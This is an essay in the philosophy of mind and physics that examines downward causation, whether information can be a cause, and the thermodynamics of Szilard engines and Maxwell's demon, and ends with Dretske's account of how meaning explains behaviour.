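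Downward causation is not circular if the wheel's rolling at noon causes its molecules to be further downhill a second later. But the exclusion argument applies to this version, because the molecules' movements at noon, together with gravity and the hill, are already enough to cause that result. Kim can reply that the wheel's rolling is identical to those movements, so there is only one cause. Sperry cannot say the same about pain, because he holds that pain is something other than the neural events that make it up, so Kim's argument applies to it in full.

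### Causes within levels

Craver and Bechtel think that talk of top-down causation usually refers to something real but wrongly describes it as a cause between levels. The obstacle to such causation is that a whole and its parts are not separate things. A difference in size is not an obstacle, since a virus can infect an elephant. In the eye, for example, light changes the shape of a molecule called rhodopsin, which starts a chain of reactions that closes sodium channels and alters the voltage of a cell in the retina. The change in the rhodopsin causes the change in voltage, but it does not cause the eye to turn light into nerve signals, because it is one stage of that process.

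Suppose someone switches on a lamp. The light causes the eye to start turning it into signals, and this activity consists partly of rhodopsin changing shape. Craver and Bechtel would say that the lamp caused the activity and that the change in the rhodopsin is part of it. They call this combination of a cause and a part–whole relation a mechanistically mediated effect. Other people might say instead that the eye's activity changed the rhodopsin.

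Their account also makes sense of how neuroscientists work. Researchers can damage a brain region and see what happens to a person's memory, or set a memory task and see what happens in the region. Changing an effect does not usually change its cause. Lengthening a shadow, for example, does not lower the sun. But if the region's activity is part of the remembering, a change in either will normally involve a change in the other.

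Craver and Bechtel admit that none of their arguments is decisive. They also assume without argument that higher-level things have effects at their own level, which is the claim the exclusion argument is meant to refute. They show how to do without downward causes, but they don't show that a pain can cause a wish.

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2021), in *A Neuroscience Levels of Explanation Approach to the Mind and the Brain*, reaches a similar position using the example of a computer. When a program adds *a* to *b*, the processor fetches two numbers and its logic gates switch. The program's step happens through the switching of the gates, so it does not come first and then cause them to switch. Rolls concludes that causes operate within each level, from one step of the program to the next and from one state of the gates to the next, but never between levels. He applies the same reasoning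 to a person who sees a familiar place and remembers whom they met there. The neurons pass from a partial pattern of firing to a full one while the person passes from a cue to a memory.

In *Mind Causality* (Rolls 2021) he applies this to the memory network itself. The number of memories that such a network can store is roughly

p = kC / (a ln(1/a))

where C is the number of connections that each neuron receives from others in the network, a is the proportion of neurons active in each memory, and k is a constant between about 0.2 and 0.3. With 12,000 connections and 2 per cent of the neurons active, the limit is about 36,000 memories. It is tempting to say that this law restricts the neurons from above. But when Rolls simulates such a network and stores too many memories, recall collapses, although no line of the program checks the limit. The neurons only respond to one another, and the law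 describes the result.

This is a good argument against treating laws as agents, but a weaker one for the claim that a decision never affects a neuron. Rolls concedes that experiments alone could not exclude such an effect, because an experimenter who changes someone's mind will also find changes in the brain. He excludes it by requiring a cause and its effect to belong to the same level, which Sperry would have rejected. Rolls's account of minds also contains a tension. He describes the mental and neural levels as different ways of describing a single system, which would leave no competition between causes. But he also says that mental events differ in kind from neural ones, and if they do, we can ask again what they contribute.

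### Higher levels as constraints

The mathematician George Ellis and the physiologist Denis Noble defend a form of downward causation that is supposed to leave physics unchanged. They hold that a higher level sets the conditions, or constraints, under which lower-level laws operate. Noble adds, in his principle of biological relativity, that no level of an organism is causally privileged.

Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007), in *Top-Down Causation by Information Control*, distinguish causes that pass on energy or some other conserved quantity from causes that only restrict what can happen. They argue that higher levels act in the second way, adding no energy, and conclude that this does not violate causal closure. But their argument treats closure as the conservation of energy and similar quantities. Kim's closure requires a sufficient physical cause, which conservation does not guarantee,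 since, as Broad saw, something might redistribute the brain's energy without adding to it.

Their evidence comes from bacteria. *E. coli* and *B. subtilis* have differently shaped versions of an enzyme called RNase P, yet a European team found that each version could do the other's job in a living cell under standard growth conditions. Auletta and colleagues take this as a sign that the cell controls its enzymes according to the results they deliver. But the experimenters suggested that the two versions share the features that matter, which seems enough to explain the result without the cell controlling either one.

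The heart is a fairer test of downward causation. A pacemaker cell fires about once a second without any signal from outside. Ions leak in through protein channels in its membrane, and the voltage across the membrane rises. At a certain voltage other channels open, ions rush in and the cell fires. More channels then let ions out, the voltage falls, and the cycle starts again. No channel has this rhythm by itself, and the rhythm stops if an experimenter holds the voltage steady with an electrode. Noble argues that the voltage belongs to the whole cell and the channels are parts of it, so the whole controls its parts.

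The experiment shows that the channels depend on the voltage. But a channel responds, after a slight delay, to the electric field where it sits, which depends on the ions around it. Craver and Bechtel could describe this as ions and channels acting on one another, with the cell's rhythm consisting of the whole sequence. The cell's main contribution is a closed membrane, without which charge would leak away. The membrane is a constraint in Ellis's sense, and it makes a difference, since a large enough puncture would stop the beat, but the closed membrane is itself an arrangement of molecules.

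The physicist Carlo Rovelli makes this objection in an exchange that Ellis (2020) reproduces in *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain*. Rovelli imagines two planets where people play chess by slightly different rules. Any difference in the rules comes with a physical difference, because players who follow different rules have different memories and therefore different synapses. This holds even though the rules look like a higher-level cause, since they affect how the pieces move. He adds that Jupiter's pull slightly affects how far a drop of water comes up a beach in Marseille, and that nobody thinks this requires more than the gravity of Jupiter's grains of matter.

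Ellis agrees as long as the structures in question stay fixed, but he argues that they change over longer periods. Learning changes the connections between neurons and the conditions under which ions move. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (Ellis, 2020) makes a similar argument about digital computers, where changing voltages determine whether electrons can flow. Ellis also points out that new signals constantly reach the brain, so its current physical state cannot determine its later states. Rovelli responds by including the sources of those signals in the physical description.

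Rovelli seems to have the stronger argument. Ellis is right that the particles in a person's head do not determine what she will do next, but causal closure requires only that the sufficient causes be physical, wherever they are. The voltages and altered connections in Ellis's examples are physical.

### The causal equivalence principle

Yurchenko wrote *Causation, Information, and Synergy in the Multiscale Brain Hierarchy* to disprove downward causation altogether. His central claim, the causal equivalence principle, is that coarse and fine descriptions of a system must give the same dynamics, or at least consistent predictions, and differ only in detail.

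He derives it from relativity, assuming that simultaneous events do not affect one another because nothing travels faster than light. The state of a whole brain at any moment is made up of the simultaneous states of its neurons, so it cannot act on any of them at that moment. We can therefore group small events into large ones, moment by moment, without omitting any or counting any twice. A chain of small events then becomes a chain of large events in the same order.

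Yurchenko's other premise is locality, the principle that a thing responds only to its immediate surroundings. He argues that if a whole acted on one of its parts, many distant events would have to affect that part at once. In a flock of starlings, each bird responds to six or seven neighbours, and a turn spreads from bird to bird without the flock steering any of them. He concludes that every scale is causally closed, so neurons affect neurons and brain states lead to brain states, but no causal chain crosses from one scale to another. This also rules out upward causation. A single neuron may start an avalanche of firing, but it does so through a long series of neighbours.

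Yurchenko agrees with Rolls about causes within levels and with Noble that no scale is privileged. He differs from Kim, whose argument removes the higher-level cause and leaves the lower one. Under Yurchenko's principle, both causes remain, each has effects at its own scale, and it is a mistake to credit them with the same effect.

Much of this depends on what Yurchenko means by a cause. Besides admitting only instantaneous states as causes, *Time, Entropy, Coarse-Graining, Causality, and Life* sets aside explanatory causes and the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, on which X causes Y if some intervention that changed X would also change Y. Holding a pacemaker cell's voltage steady is such an intervention, so by Woodward's standard the voltage is a cause of what the channels do. Yurchenko would call the voltage a reason at most, as he does smoking in the case of cancer.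 This suggests that his principle is less a refutation of Noble than a narrower use of the word "cause".

Yurchenko's appeal to the speed of light also excludes only the same-moment version of downward causation, which Kim had already excluded. Light crosses a human head in under a billionth of a second, while a neuron's spike lasts about a thousandth. He also assumes that the effect of several events together is the sum of the effects that each would have separately. This is not true of neurons, since a neuron that fires only when it receives two signals does not fire in response to either one alone. The principle may hold without the assumption, since a brain state would still consist of the states of its neurons.

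A more serious problem appears when Yurchenko applies the principle to consciousness. He argues that a conscious state cannot affect the next brain state because causes do not act across scales. But he also says that conscious states emerge from brain states at the largest scale. The woman's decision to stop worrying is no bigger than the brain state that realises it, so if the decision influenced her next brain state, it would not be acting across spatial scales. If the decision is that brain state, as an identity theorist would say, Yurchenko's own principle makes it a cause of the next one. To deny that the decision has any effect, he has to treat the two as distinct, and his reason for doing so is that consciousness is informational and that information has no causal power beyond that of matter.

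## One message in ink, sound and light: can information be a cause?

Whether information has causal power of its own is easier to test outside the brain, where its carriers are familiar. A man leaving for work wants his daughter to turn the oven off at six. He can write her a note, phone her or text her. Ink absorbs light, a voice moves air and a screen emits light, but in all three cases she turns the oven off at six.

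### The argument from the three carriers

The argument that the information had this effect, rather than the ink, air or light, goes as follows:

1. The written, spoken and displayed instructions all lead to the same action.
2. The ink, the sound and the screen have no physical feature in common that would explain this.
3. They do have the information in common.
4. When different things have the same effect, the cause is whatever they have in common.
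5. So the cause of the action is the information and not the matter that carries it.

Ellis reasons similarly about computers in *Recognising Top-Down Causation* (2012). A program can run on different machines, and on many microscopic states of one machine, so he treats equivalence classes as the important variables. Each class is the set of all low-level states that correspond to one high-level state, such as all the circuits that compute the same logical function. He concludes that the mind is not a physical entity but certainly has effects, and cites the reader's own computer as proof. But the computer shows only that its designers' thoughts had effects, and an identity theorist would say that those thoughts were brain states. Auletta and colleagues also describe equivalence classes as abstract configurations rather than physical states, but still count them as the effective causes at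 the higher level.

The argument looks stronger if we vary the message and the medium separately. If the man writes "on" instead of "off", he changes only a little ink, but his daughter leaves the oven on. If he writes the original instruction in green capitals on the back of an envelope, he makes a much larger physical change, but she still turns the oven off.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Aspirin and a nap can both cure a headache but may have nothing else in common. The slip, the call and the screen have more in common, since each is a form of the instruction that the daughter can recognise. But if her grandmother, who reads no English, finds the slip, the oven stays on, so what the carriers share depends partly on who receives them. The argument is also compatible with a purely physical explanation, in which three different signals lead to similar activity in the daughter's brain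 and that activity moves her hand.

### Where the message is

Most philosophers take causes to be events that happen at particular times, and a message does not seem to be one. In *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory*, Timpson (2006) starts from Shannon's description of communication as reproducing at one place a message selected at another. He defines information in the technical sense as what a source produces that the receiver must be able to reproduce for the transmission to succeed.

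In the oven case, the father produces a string of letters. The ink marks on the slip are one token of the string and the lit pixels on the phone are another. He sent the string itself, whichever token we point to. So Timpson concludes that a piece of information is a type. The slip is on the kitchen table and the phone is in the daughter's pocket, but the string has no location. Timpson distinguishes such pieces of information from bits, which measure how far we can compress what a source produces, but neither a string nor a number of bits is an event.

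Timpson argues that "information" is an abstract noun whose role was never to name a substance. "Caloric", by contrast, was the name of the substance physicists once thought heat was, and investigation showed that there was no such substance. Timpson does not conclude that information is unreal, since for a type to exist it is enough that there are facts about which objects would count as its tokens. In his thesis, *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, he treats the everyday word as an abstract noun too, and recommends understanding it through simpler words such as the verb "inform".

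This counts against the idea that information travels down the telephone line and does something at the other end. It is less damaging to the claim that information matters to what happens, because properties are also abstract, and a paperweight's mass still accounts for the depth of the dent it leaves. Timpson's advice about the verb also suggests that the father's informing his daughter is a better candidate for the cause, since it is an event with a date and a place.

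### A message has no energy

The philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe developed conserved-quantity accounts of causation, on which one thing affects another only by exchanging energy, momentum or some other quantity that physics conserves. The light from the slip and the sound of the voice have energy, but the instruction has none. The information is the same whether the father whispers it or shouts it with a hundred thousand times as much power. On these accounts, then, only the carriers of the information have effects.

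However, the same accounts exclude many other things that people ordinarily count as causes. Suppose the father says before he leaves, "If I haven't rung by six, turn the oven off." He does not ring, and she turns it off. No energy passes from him to her at six, yet most people would say she acted because he had not rung. Anna's failure to water her plant raises the same problem. Someone who counts such absences as causes cannot deny that information can be a cause merely because it has no energy.

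### Sharing bits without causing, and causing without sharing bits

Statistical information does not show what causes what. The woman's worry and her neurons would share the same 0.28 bits whether the worry drove the neurons, the neurons drove the worry, or adrenaline drove both. Each switch on the staircase controls the light but shares no information with it.

A message can be like the staircase light. Suppose that on any evening the father is as likely to want the oven on as off, and that he wants to hide the instruction from anyone who sees only half of it. Each morning he tosses a coin and writes the result, 0 or 1, on the slip; call this number X. Later he sends his daughter a second number, Y. He makes Y different from X if he wants the oven on, and the same as X if he wants it off. She turns the oven on only if the numbers differ. This rule is the exclusive-or function. Z stands for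 what she does with the oven:

| X (slip) | Y (phone) | Z (oven) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | on |
| 1 | 1 | off |

All four rows are equally likely, so Z is "on" half the time and its entropy H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who sees a 1 on the slip still can't tell whether the oven is on, since it is on in one of the two rows with X = 1 and off in the other. The remaining uncertainty, H(Z|X), is 1 bit, so I(X;Z) = 1 − 1 = 0. The same calculation gives I(Y;Z) = 0. Someone who sees both numbers has no uncertainty left, so I(X,Y;Z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Yet the slip and the phone message are both causes of what she does, since she would do the opposite if either number were changed.

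The bit that appears when the two numbers are combined can seem to come from nothing. Farnsworth describes a cipher of this kind built from two exclusive-or gates, and he locates the bit in the physical arrangement of the gates and their wiring, which an observer of the separate signals does not see. In the family's case, the counterpart of that arrangement is the rule that father and daughter agreed on.

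### Transfer entropy

Neuroscientists who want to know which of two regions influences the other often use transfer entropy, a measure that Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. It is the amount by which the past of X reduces uncertainty about the present of Y, when we already know the past of Y:

T(X→Y) = I(Y now ; past of X | past of Y)

This improves on mutual information because it takes the order of time into account and has a direction, so the value from X to Y can differ from the value from Y to X. If one neuron regularly fires just after another, the record of the earlier one helps to predict the later one, but not the other way round.

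It still fails in the oven case. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) consider two random series whose exclusive-or sets the next value of a third. The transfer entropy from each of the two is 0 bits, although together they determine the third completely. Causation entropy, a related measure that also takes the other input's past into account, gives 1 bit for each input. The total is 2 bits, but the output has only 1 bit of entropy.

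Their other example resembles a lamp with a single button that turns it on or off. At each step, someone presses the button with probability one half. Neither the presses nor the lamp's earlier state alone reveals whether the lamp is on now, but the two together do. Transfer entropy assigns the whole bit to the button. If we instead ask what the lamp's earlier state adds to the button, the same reasoning assigns the whole bit to the lamp. James and colleagues explain that conditioning on the lamp's past does not only subtract its influence, but can also add information that the two sources provide only jointly. They accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty but reject the common reading of it as a flow of information.

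Exclusive-or is an extreme case. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) covers all sixteen logic gates with two inputs. For the six in which at most one input affects the output, transfer entropy gives the right causal relations. It gives zero for exclusive-or and its negation. An AND gate, which fires only if both inputs do, falls in between. With fair inputs, each input alone shares about 0.31 bits with the output, and the two together share about 0.81.

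Transfer entropy can also suggest a cause where there is none. During a storm, a light sensor's record of flashes helps predict what a microphone picks up a few seconds later. But the lightning discharge causes both the flash and the thunder, so covering the sensor would not change what the microphone picks up.

These results count against treating a number of bits as a measure of causal contribution, let alone as a cause. They don't refute the argument from the three carriers, because the slip and the phone message do carry the instruction when she has both. But even then, two marks in particular places and a person who compares them produce the action.

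### Information as a property or a variable

The simplest answer to Timpson is that events have effects because of their properties, and some of these properties are informational. The daughter's reading of the slip is an event that happens at a particular time, and it has the property of being a reading of that instruction. On this view information can be part of a cause, but the view faces the exclusion argument, because the particular pattern of light that reaches her eyes, together with the state of her brain, seems enough to produce what follows.

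Liz (2009), in *World and mind, information and semantic content*, treats information as Kim treats pain, as a second-order property that supervenes on physical ones. Things that have information have causes and effects, but having certain information does not determine any particular causal relation. The slip carries the same instruction if it falls behind the fridge, where it changes nothing. Liz compares information to shape, which also does not determine particular effects by itself, though he allows that it can limit what a thing can do, sometimes considerably. On that comparison, information has the same weak causal power as the shape of a key.

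People who take facts or variables as causal relata can avoid the trouble about dates. Let the variable M have two values, "off" and "on", and let another variable stand for the medium. Changing M changes what the daughter does, but changing only the medium does not. On an interventionist view, that makes M a cause of what she does. Beck (2017), in *Causation, Information, and Physics*, even says that causation and information are identical as tools, since both pick out correlations that we can control. He adds that this does not require information to be a fundamental ingredient of the world.

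In *Ideal Observations*, the philosopher Oliver Lean distinguishes causation from information by the purpose of reasoning about each. People reason about causes to work out what would change if they altered something, and about information to work out what they could learn by observing it. The father can use the slip to affect what his daughter does, and she can use it to find out what he wants. Lean holds that these may be two ways of thinking about one system, with no deep difference between the things they describe.

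Lean reports that Holly Andersen's *Patterns, Information, and Causation* (2017) treats information as a measure of pattern over a causal structure. On this view, the causal structure must exist before there is any information to measure, so information cannot be what gives the structure its power.

All of these accounts support the weak claim that the daughter would have acted differently if the information had been different, but none of them gives information a power that the ink, the air and her brain lack.

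### Patterns that constrain forces

Farnsworth tries to explain how information can be a cause. In his view, physical causation is the action of forces under constraints, and physical patterns supply the constraints. Forces come only from fundamental particles, but a pattern of any size specifies where those particles are, and so where the forces act. For example, lipid molecules can form a membrane, which can fold into a tube that directs a flow of fluid. The tube does this through the arrangement of its molecules, without adding any new force.

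He uses this to answer the exclusion argument. If we included the forces in the cause we cite at each level, we would count them several times, and the effect would have too many causes. So we should count the forces once, and we can then add the constraints from patterns at every level, since these are not further forces. He concludes that higher-level patterns can affect lower-level ones, although he admits that "downward constraint" would be a more precise name than "downward causation".

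Farnsworth is right that a force and an arrangement contribute in different ways, but it is less clear that the higher levels in his scheme add anything. They resemble the lines of a postal address. One pattern places particles within a molecule, another places molecules within a membrane, and another places the membrane within a cell. None of the lines is redundant, but together they only specify where every particle is, which a physicalist like Kim already includes in the physical cause. On this reading, the pattern has effects because it is part of the physical cause, and it has no power beyond that of matter.

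This defence also doesn't show that the message itself has causal power, which the original argument needed. The ink on the slip and the pressure wave from the father's voice are quite different arrangements of matter. They share what Farnsworth calls formal information, a message considered apart from any medium. He regards this as useful for understanding computation but as "only an intellectual tool", since real information always has some physical form. He therefore defends only the causal power of each pattern separately.

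### Causation as the transfer of information

John Collier, a philosopher of science, took a bolder approach from 1999 onwards. According to *How to Find Productive Causes in Big Data*, he held that causation *is* the transmission of information between two objects or events. The lack of energy is then no objection, because a cause does not have to transfer energy.

Collier's account has attracted people who think that a cause must produce its effect but are unhappy with the usual accounts of production. In *Why theories of causality need production*, Illari says the main weaknesses of those accounts are that they apply to too few cases and handle absences badly, and she argues that an account based on Collier's work solves both problems. The conserved-quantity view has both weaknesses, since psychologists and economists seldom track energy, and no energy passes when the father fails to ring.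 But the daughter still learns something from his silence, because she would have heard from him if he had wanted the oven left on.

Even if Collier is right, his account does little to explain mental causation. It applies to every cause, so a thought would transmit information in the same sense as a billiard ball does when it strikes another. It also treats information as what passes from cause to effect, not as an additional cause. Its supporters cannot simply adopt Shannon's measure either, because in the exclusive-or case the slip alone shares no information with what the daughter does, although changing the slip would change what she does.

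### Szilard's engine

Physics appears to offer a case where information has the strong kind of power, because some engines seem to turn it into work. The idea goes back to 1867, when James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones. The demon would create a temperature difference without doing any work, which would break the second law of thermodynamics, that the total entropy of a closed system cannot fall.

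In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the demon to an engine with one molecule, which moves around a chamber of volume V at temperature T. The cycle goes as follows:

1. The operator slides in a partition that divides the chamber in half and traps the molecule on one side.
2. The operator finds out which side the molecule is on and records the result in a memory.
3. The operator attaches a weight so that it will rise as the partition moves away from the molecule.
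4. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and pushes it to the end of the chamber. It draws heat from the surroundings as it does so, which keeps its temperature constant.
5. The operator removes the partition, and the gas is back where it started.

The pressure of a one-molecule gas is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the work it does as it expands from half the chamber to the whole is

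W = ∫ (kT/V′) dV′ from V/2 to V = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A milligram of sand falling one millimetre releases more than three trillion times as much. Still, the engine seems to turn heat entirely into work, which the second law forbids. The operator needs one bit of information to run it, because someone who attached the weight without looking would lower it as often as raise it.

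Szilard suspected that measurement creates enough entropy to make up for the gain. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer attributed the compensating entropy to erasing a record instead. After the cycle the gas has returned to its initial state, but the memory holds a 0 or a 1, depending on where the molecule was. The demon must reset the memory to a blank state before using it again. By Landauer's principle, resetting one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, the same 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. De Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025) take a similar view in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, arguing that the demon must keep its information in a physical device and that the second law holds once we include that device in the analysis.

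### Engines that physicists have built

In 2010, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues in Japan built an engine of this type, described in *Information heat engine*. They fixed a particle made of polystyrene beads, each 287 nanometres across, to the glass roof of a chamber of liquid, where collisions with the liquid's molecules turned it at random. An electric field gave the particle lower energy at some angles than at others, like steps on a spiral staircase, and left alone it drifted down.

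Every 44 milliseconds a camera and computer measured the particle's angle. Occasionally a random knock had carried it into a region partway towards the next step up, and the computer then shifted the field by half a cycle, so that the particle usually slid on to the higher step and could not easily slip back. Otherwise the computer did nothing. With a delay of 1.1 milliseconds between measurement and response, the particle climbed the stairs, gaining on average 0.062 kT more free energy (the energy available for work) than the field had put into it.

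The particle was in the right region in 5.9 per cent of the cycles, so each measurement yielded 0.22 nats, or about a third of a bit. According to the theory that Toyabe and colleagues tested, the average gain cannot exceed kT times the information in nats, which here is 0.22 kT. The engine therefore reached about 28 per cent of its limit.

They describe this as converting information into free energy, but *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) explains that the energy came from the random motion of the surrounding liquid, which the feedback turned in one direction. The computer used far more energy than the particle gained, and Toyabe and colleagues say that the second law holds once the computer is included. They also varied the delay. When the computer waited too long, the particle had already slid back, and it went downstairs even though the camera was still measuring it in every cycle.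 The effect depended on a particular record leading to a particular switching of the field at the right moment.

Experimenters have since made information engines in other materials, including nanoscale solid-state devices and DNA, according to *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines* (2025). In one that de Oliveira Junior and colleagues describe, the demon needs neither a camera nor a computer to read the result. A superconducting circuit with two energy levels serves as the gas, and a microwave cavity is the memory. A pulse fills the cavity with photons only if the circuit is in its lower state. If the circuit is in its upper state, the cavity stays empty and a second pulse draws the circuit's energy out as work. If the cavity is full, its photons shift the circuit's frequency, and the second pulse has little effect. The experimenters then reset the cavity. The record here is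 the photons in the cavity, which control the outcome by ordinary physical interaction.

### Norton's criticism

The philosopher of physics John Norton thinks that information plays no fundamental part in any of this. Shannon's formula for entropy and the formula for thermodynamic entropy both contain the sum of p log p, but in *Thermodynamics not Information and Computation defeats Maxwell's Demon* (2026), Norton argues that the probabilities mean different things. A free molecule in a chamber wanders between the left half and the right, and its probabilities describe how often it is in each. A molecule that serves as a memory must stay on one side, and a probability of one half describes only our ignorance of which side.

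Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, considers what Landauer's principle implies for a memory that holds a 0 nine times out of ten. Its information entropy is about 0.33k, so erasing it should create less thermodynamic entropy than erasing a memory equally likely to hold either digit. But he says the procedures physicists have proposed always create k ln 2, or about 0.69k. If he is right, the amount created depends on the physical process of removing the barrier between two states, regardless of what anyone knows about them.

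Norton also thinks that the standard analysis ignores thermal fluctuations. Any molecular-sized step, such as sliding in the partition, can reverse itself by chance. Making completion twenty times as likely as reversal requires creating about 3k of entropy (k ln 20), which is more than four times the amount the engine was supposed to save, and the cycle has several steps. He adds that some proposed demons gather no information. For example, the physicist Marian Smoluchowski imagined a trapdoor on a light spring that only fast molecules could push open. It fails because its own thermal motion makes it flap.

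Landauer's principle still has defenders. *Landauer Defended* upholds a proof that a machine which broke the principle could also break the second law. Norton and Wayne Myrvold have agreed that Norton's result about fluctuations is compatible with Myrvold's proof of the principle, which takes fluctuations into account. But proofs that start from the second law face an older objection from John Earman and Norton. If Maxwell's demon is a physical system that obeys the second law, we already know that it must fail, and calling the entropy it must produce informational adds no new principle.

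Neither side needs information to have a power beyond that of matter. The heat of the surroundings supplies the energy, and the physical state of the memory determines where that energy goes. If the memory had been in a different state, the weight would have fallen, so the information matters in the weak sense, as the father's choice between "on" and "off" does. A supporter of the strong claim can still point out that the limit of kT times the information holds whether the memory is a cavity, a computer or a trapped molecule. But this limit, like Rolls's limit on the memories a network can store, doesn't move any of the parts.

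The engine also differs from the father's message in that the photons in the cavity shift the circuit's frequency whether or not they are about anything, while the slip of paper works only on someone who understands it.

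## A coin in a vending machine: does what a state means make a difference?

The daughter turns the oven off because she understands the slip of paper, and her understanding depends on her neurons. But a neuron responds to the chemicals that reach its membrane, and it seems to respond the same way whether or not those chemicals are part of a thought about an oven. The American philosopher Fred Dretske worked on this problem for many years.

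In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that the glass would have broken even if the words she sang had meant nothing. *It Is What You Think* quotes a similar remark he made in 1990, that a brick's being made in Hoboken is irrelevant to why it broke a window.

*Minds, machines, and money* (Dretske, 1998) compares a belief to a coin in a vending machine. The machine responds to the coin's shape, size and density. A worthless metal disc with the right measurements would buy a can of cola, and a gold sovereign would probably drop into the reject tray. A coin is money because of a fact about society, roughly that people accept it as payment, and the machine cannot detect that fact. Similarly, a neural state seems to count as a belief about the oven because of its relation to the oven,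 which the neurons next to it cannot detect. If the comparison is right, the daughter's belief moves her hand, as the coin releases the can, but the fact that the belief is about the oven plays no part in causing the movement.

This worry differs from the exclusion argument, and Kim's solution of identifying each belief with a neural state does not obviously remove it, because a coin is identical to a piece of metal and its value still has no effect on the machine.

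Dretske wrote that if beliefs and desires had no causal relevance to behaviour, he could not see why they would be worth having. He also wrote that we can reject from the start any theory of meaning that makes meaning causally irrelevant to behaviour.

The comparison also suggests how meaning could make a difference. The manufacturer designed the vending machine to accept discs of that size, rather than shirt buttons, because discs of that size were money. Although the coin's value has no effect on the mechanism today, the value of such coins is a large part of why the mechanism exists.

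### Triggering and structuring causes

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains Dretske's answer with a house thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that sets the process off now. The structuring cause is that somebody once connected the thermostat to the heater, which explains why it turns on the heater and not the washing machine. Similarly, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming conditions are the structuring causes.

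Dretske then argues, unusually, that behaviour is a process in which an internal state, C, causes a bodily movement, M. A woman's arm can rise because someone else lifts it, so her raising it is more than the movement. A physiologist who traces the impulses from C to the muscles has explained M. But someone who asks why she raised her arm wants to know why C causes M, rather than some other movement or none, and Dretske thinks her reasons explain that. The two explanations don't compete, because they explain different things. In the terms of the exclusion argument, the neural state is enough to produce the movement only because the nervous system has certain connections, and the reasons explain why it has them.

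However, a structuring cause need not involve meaning. In *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, a discussion published by The Transmitter, the philosopher Aliya Rumana describes experiments in which people stop a movement they have already started. Adam Aron and Russell Poldrack suggested in 2004 that the inhibiting signal, from a region of the right frontal lobe, catches up with the movement because its pathway through the brain is shorter. The length of the pathway is a structuring cause, but it has nothing to do with what the signal means. Dretske therefore has to show that in some cases the connections exist because of what a state means.

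### A rat learns about a light

He finds these cases in learning. He starts from natural signs, or indicators, in the sense in which smoke indicates fire and tree rings indicate growth. As Ludwig states the definition, C indicates some condition F if, given certain background conditions,

P(F | C) = 1

Dretske's own example is his doorbell, which indicates that someone is at the door. It would not indicate this in a neighbourhood where animals regularly pressed doorbells.

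Beliefs can be wrong but indicators cannot, because if F can be absent when C occurs, C does not indicate F. Dretske therefore appeals to function. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature changes, as many pieces of metal do, but a designer has given this one the function of indicating the temperature. If the strip sticks, it misrepresents the temperature. An animal's brain has no designer, so Dretske proposes that learning can give its internal states their functions.

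Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, illustrates the proposal with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage where pressing a bar can deliver food. Here pressing works only while a light is on. F is the light's being on, M is pressing the bar, and C is a state of the rat's visual system that occurs when the light is on. Learning then goes as follows:

1. Before training, C already indicates that the light is on, because of the way the rat's eyes and brain work. It has no influence on pressing.
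2. The rat sometimes presses the bar. If the light happens to be on, food arrives.
3. The food strengthens the connection between C and pressing.
4. C comes to cause pressing, and it does so because it indicated the light.
5. C now has the function of indicating the light, so it represents the light as being on. If a blow to the head produces C in the dark, C misrepresents the light.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the "because" in the fourth step. Suppose the rat presses 40 times with the light on and 40 times with it off. Each press with food strengthens every active state's connection to pressing by one unit, and each press without food weakens it by one unit. C is active during all 40 presses with food and no others, so its connection gains 40 units. A state that comes and goes at random is active during about 20 presses of each kind, so its connection ends up about where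 it started. C gains control of the pressing because of its relation to the light.

The rat's desires matter too, since a trained rat that isn't hungry will not press the bar. Dretske identifies the desire for a reward with the tendency to form connections that lead to that reward, so the desire for food also helps explain why C now causes pressing.

When the light comes on the next day and the rat presses the bar, the light is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is that C indicated the light during training. This lets information affect behaviour without any strange forces, because reward altered the connections by ordinary physical means.

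It is less clear which piece of information had the effect. In Stich's version of the experiment, one switch turns on the light and closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. C therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, and that pressing the bar will bring food. Stich says he has no idea how to decide which of these C has the function of indicating. He has the same trouble with Fido, a dog whose owner, Clyde, beats him when drunk. Fido learns to hide in the basement when he hears Clyde fumbling with the lock. His internal state indicates a noise, a drunken owner and a likely beating. These always occurred together, so the beatings would have built the same connection whichever one we took as the content. The training explains why Fido hides, but that explanation does not seem to depend on his state meaning "Clyde is drunk" rather than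 "I am about to be beaten".

### Past signs and present meanings

Ludwig thinks the account has a deeper fault in the order of its fourth and fifth steps. C represents the light only once it has the function of indicating it, and by then C already causes pressing. So C's representing the light cannot explain how C came to cause pressing. The explanation is that C *indicated* the light during training, as smoke indicates fire.

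He also shows this by substituting Dretske's definition of representation into Dretske's explanation. Dretske wants to say that C causes pressing because C represents the light. By his definition, "C represents the light" means that C came to cause some movement because it indicated the light. The explanation then becomes that C causes pressing because C came to cause some movement because it indicated the light. This includes much of what it was supposed to explain.

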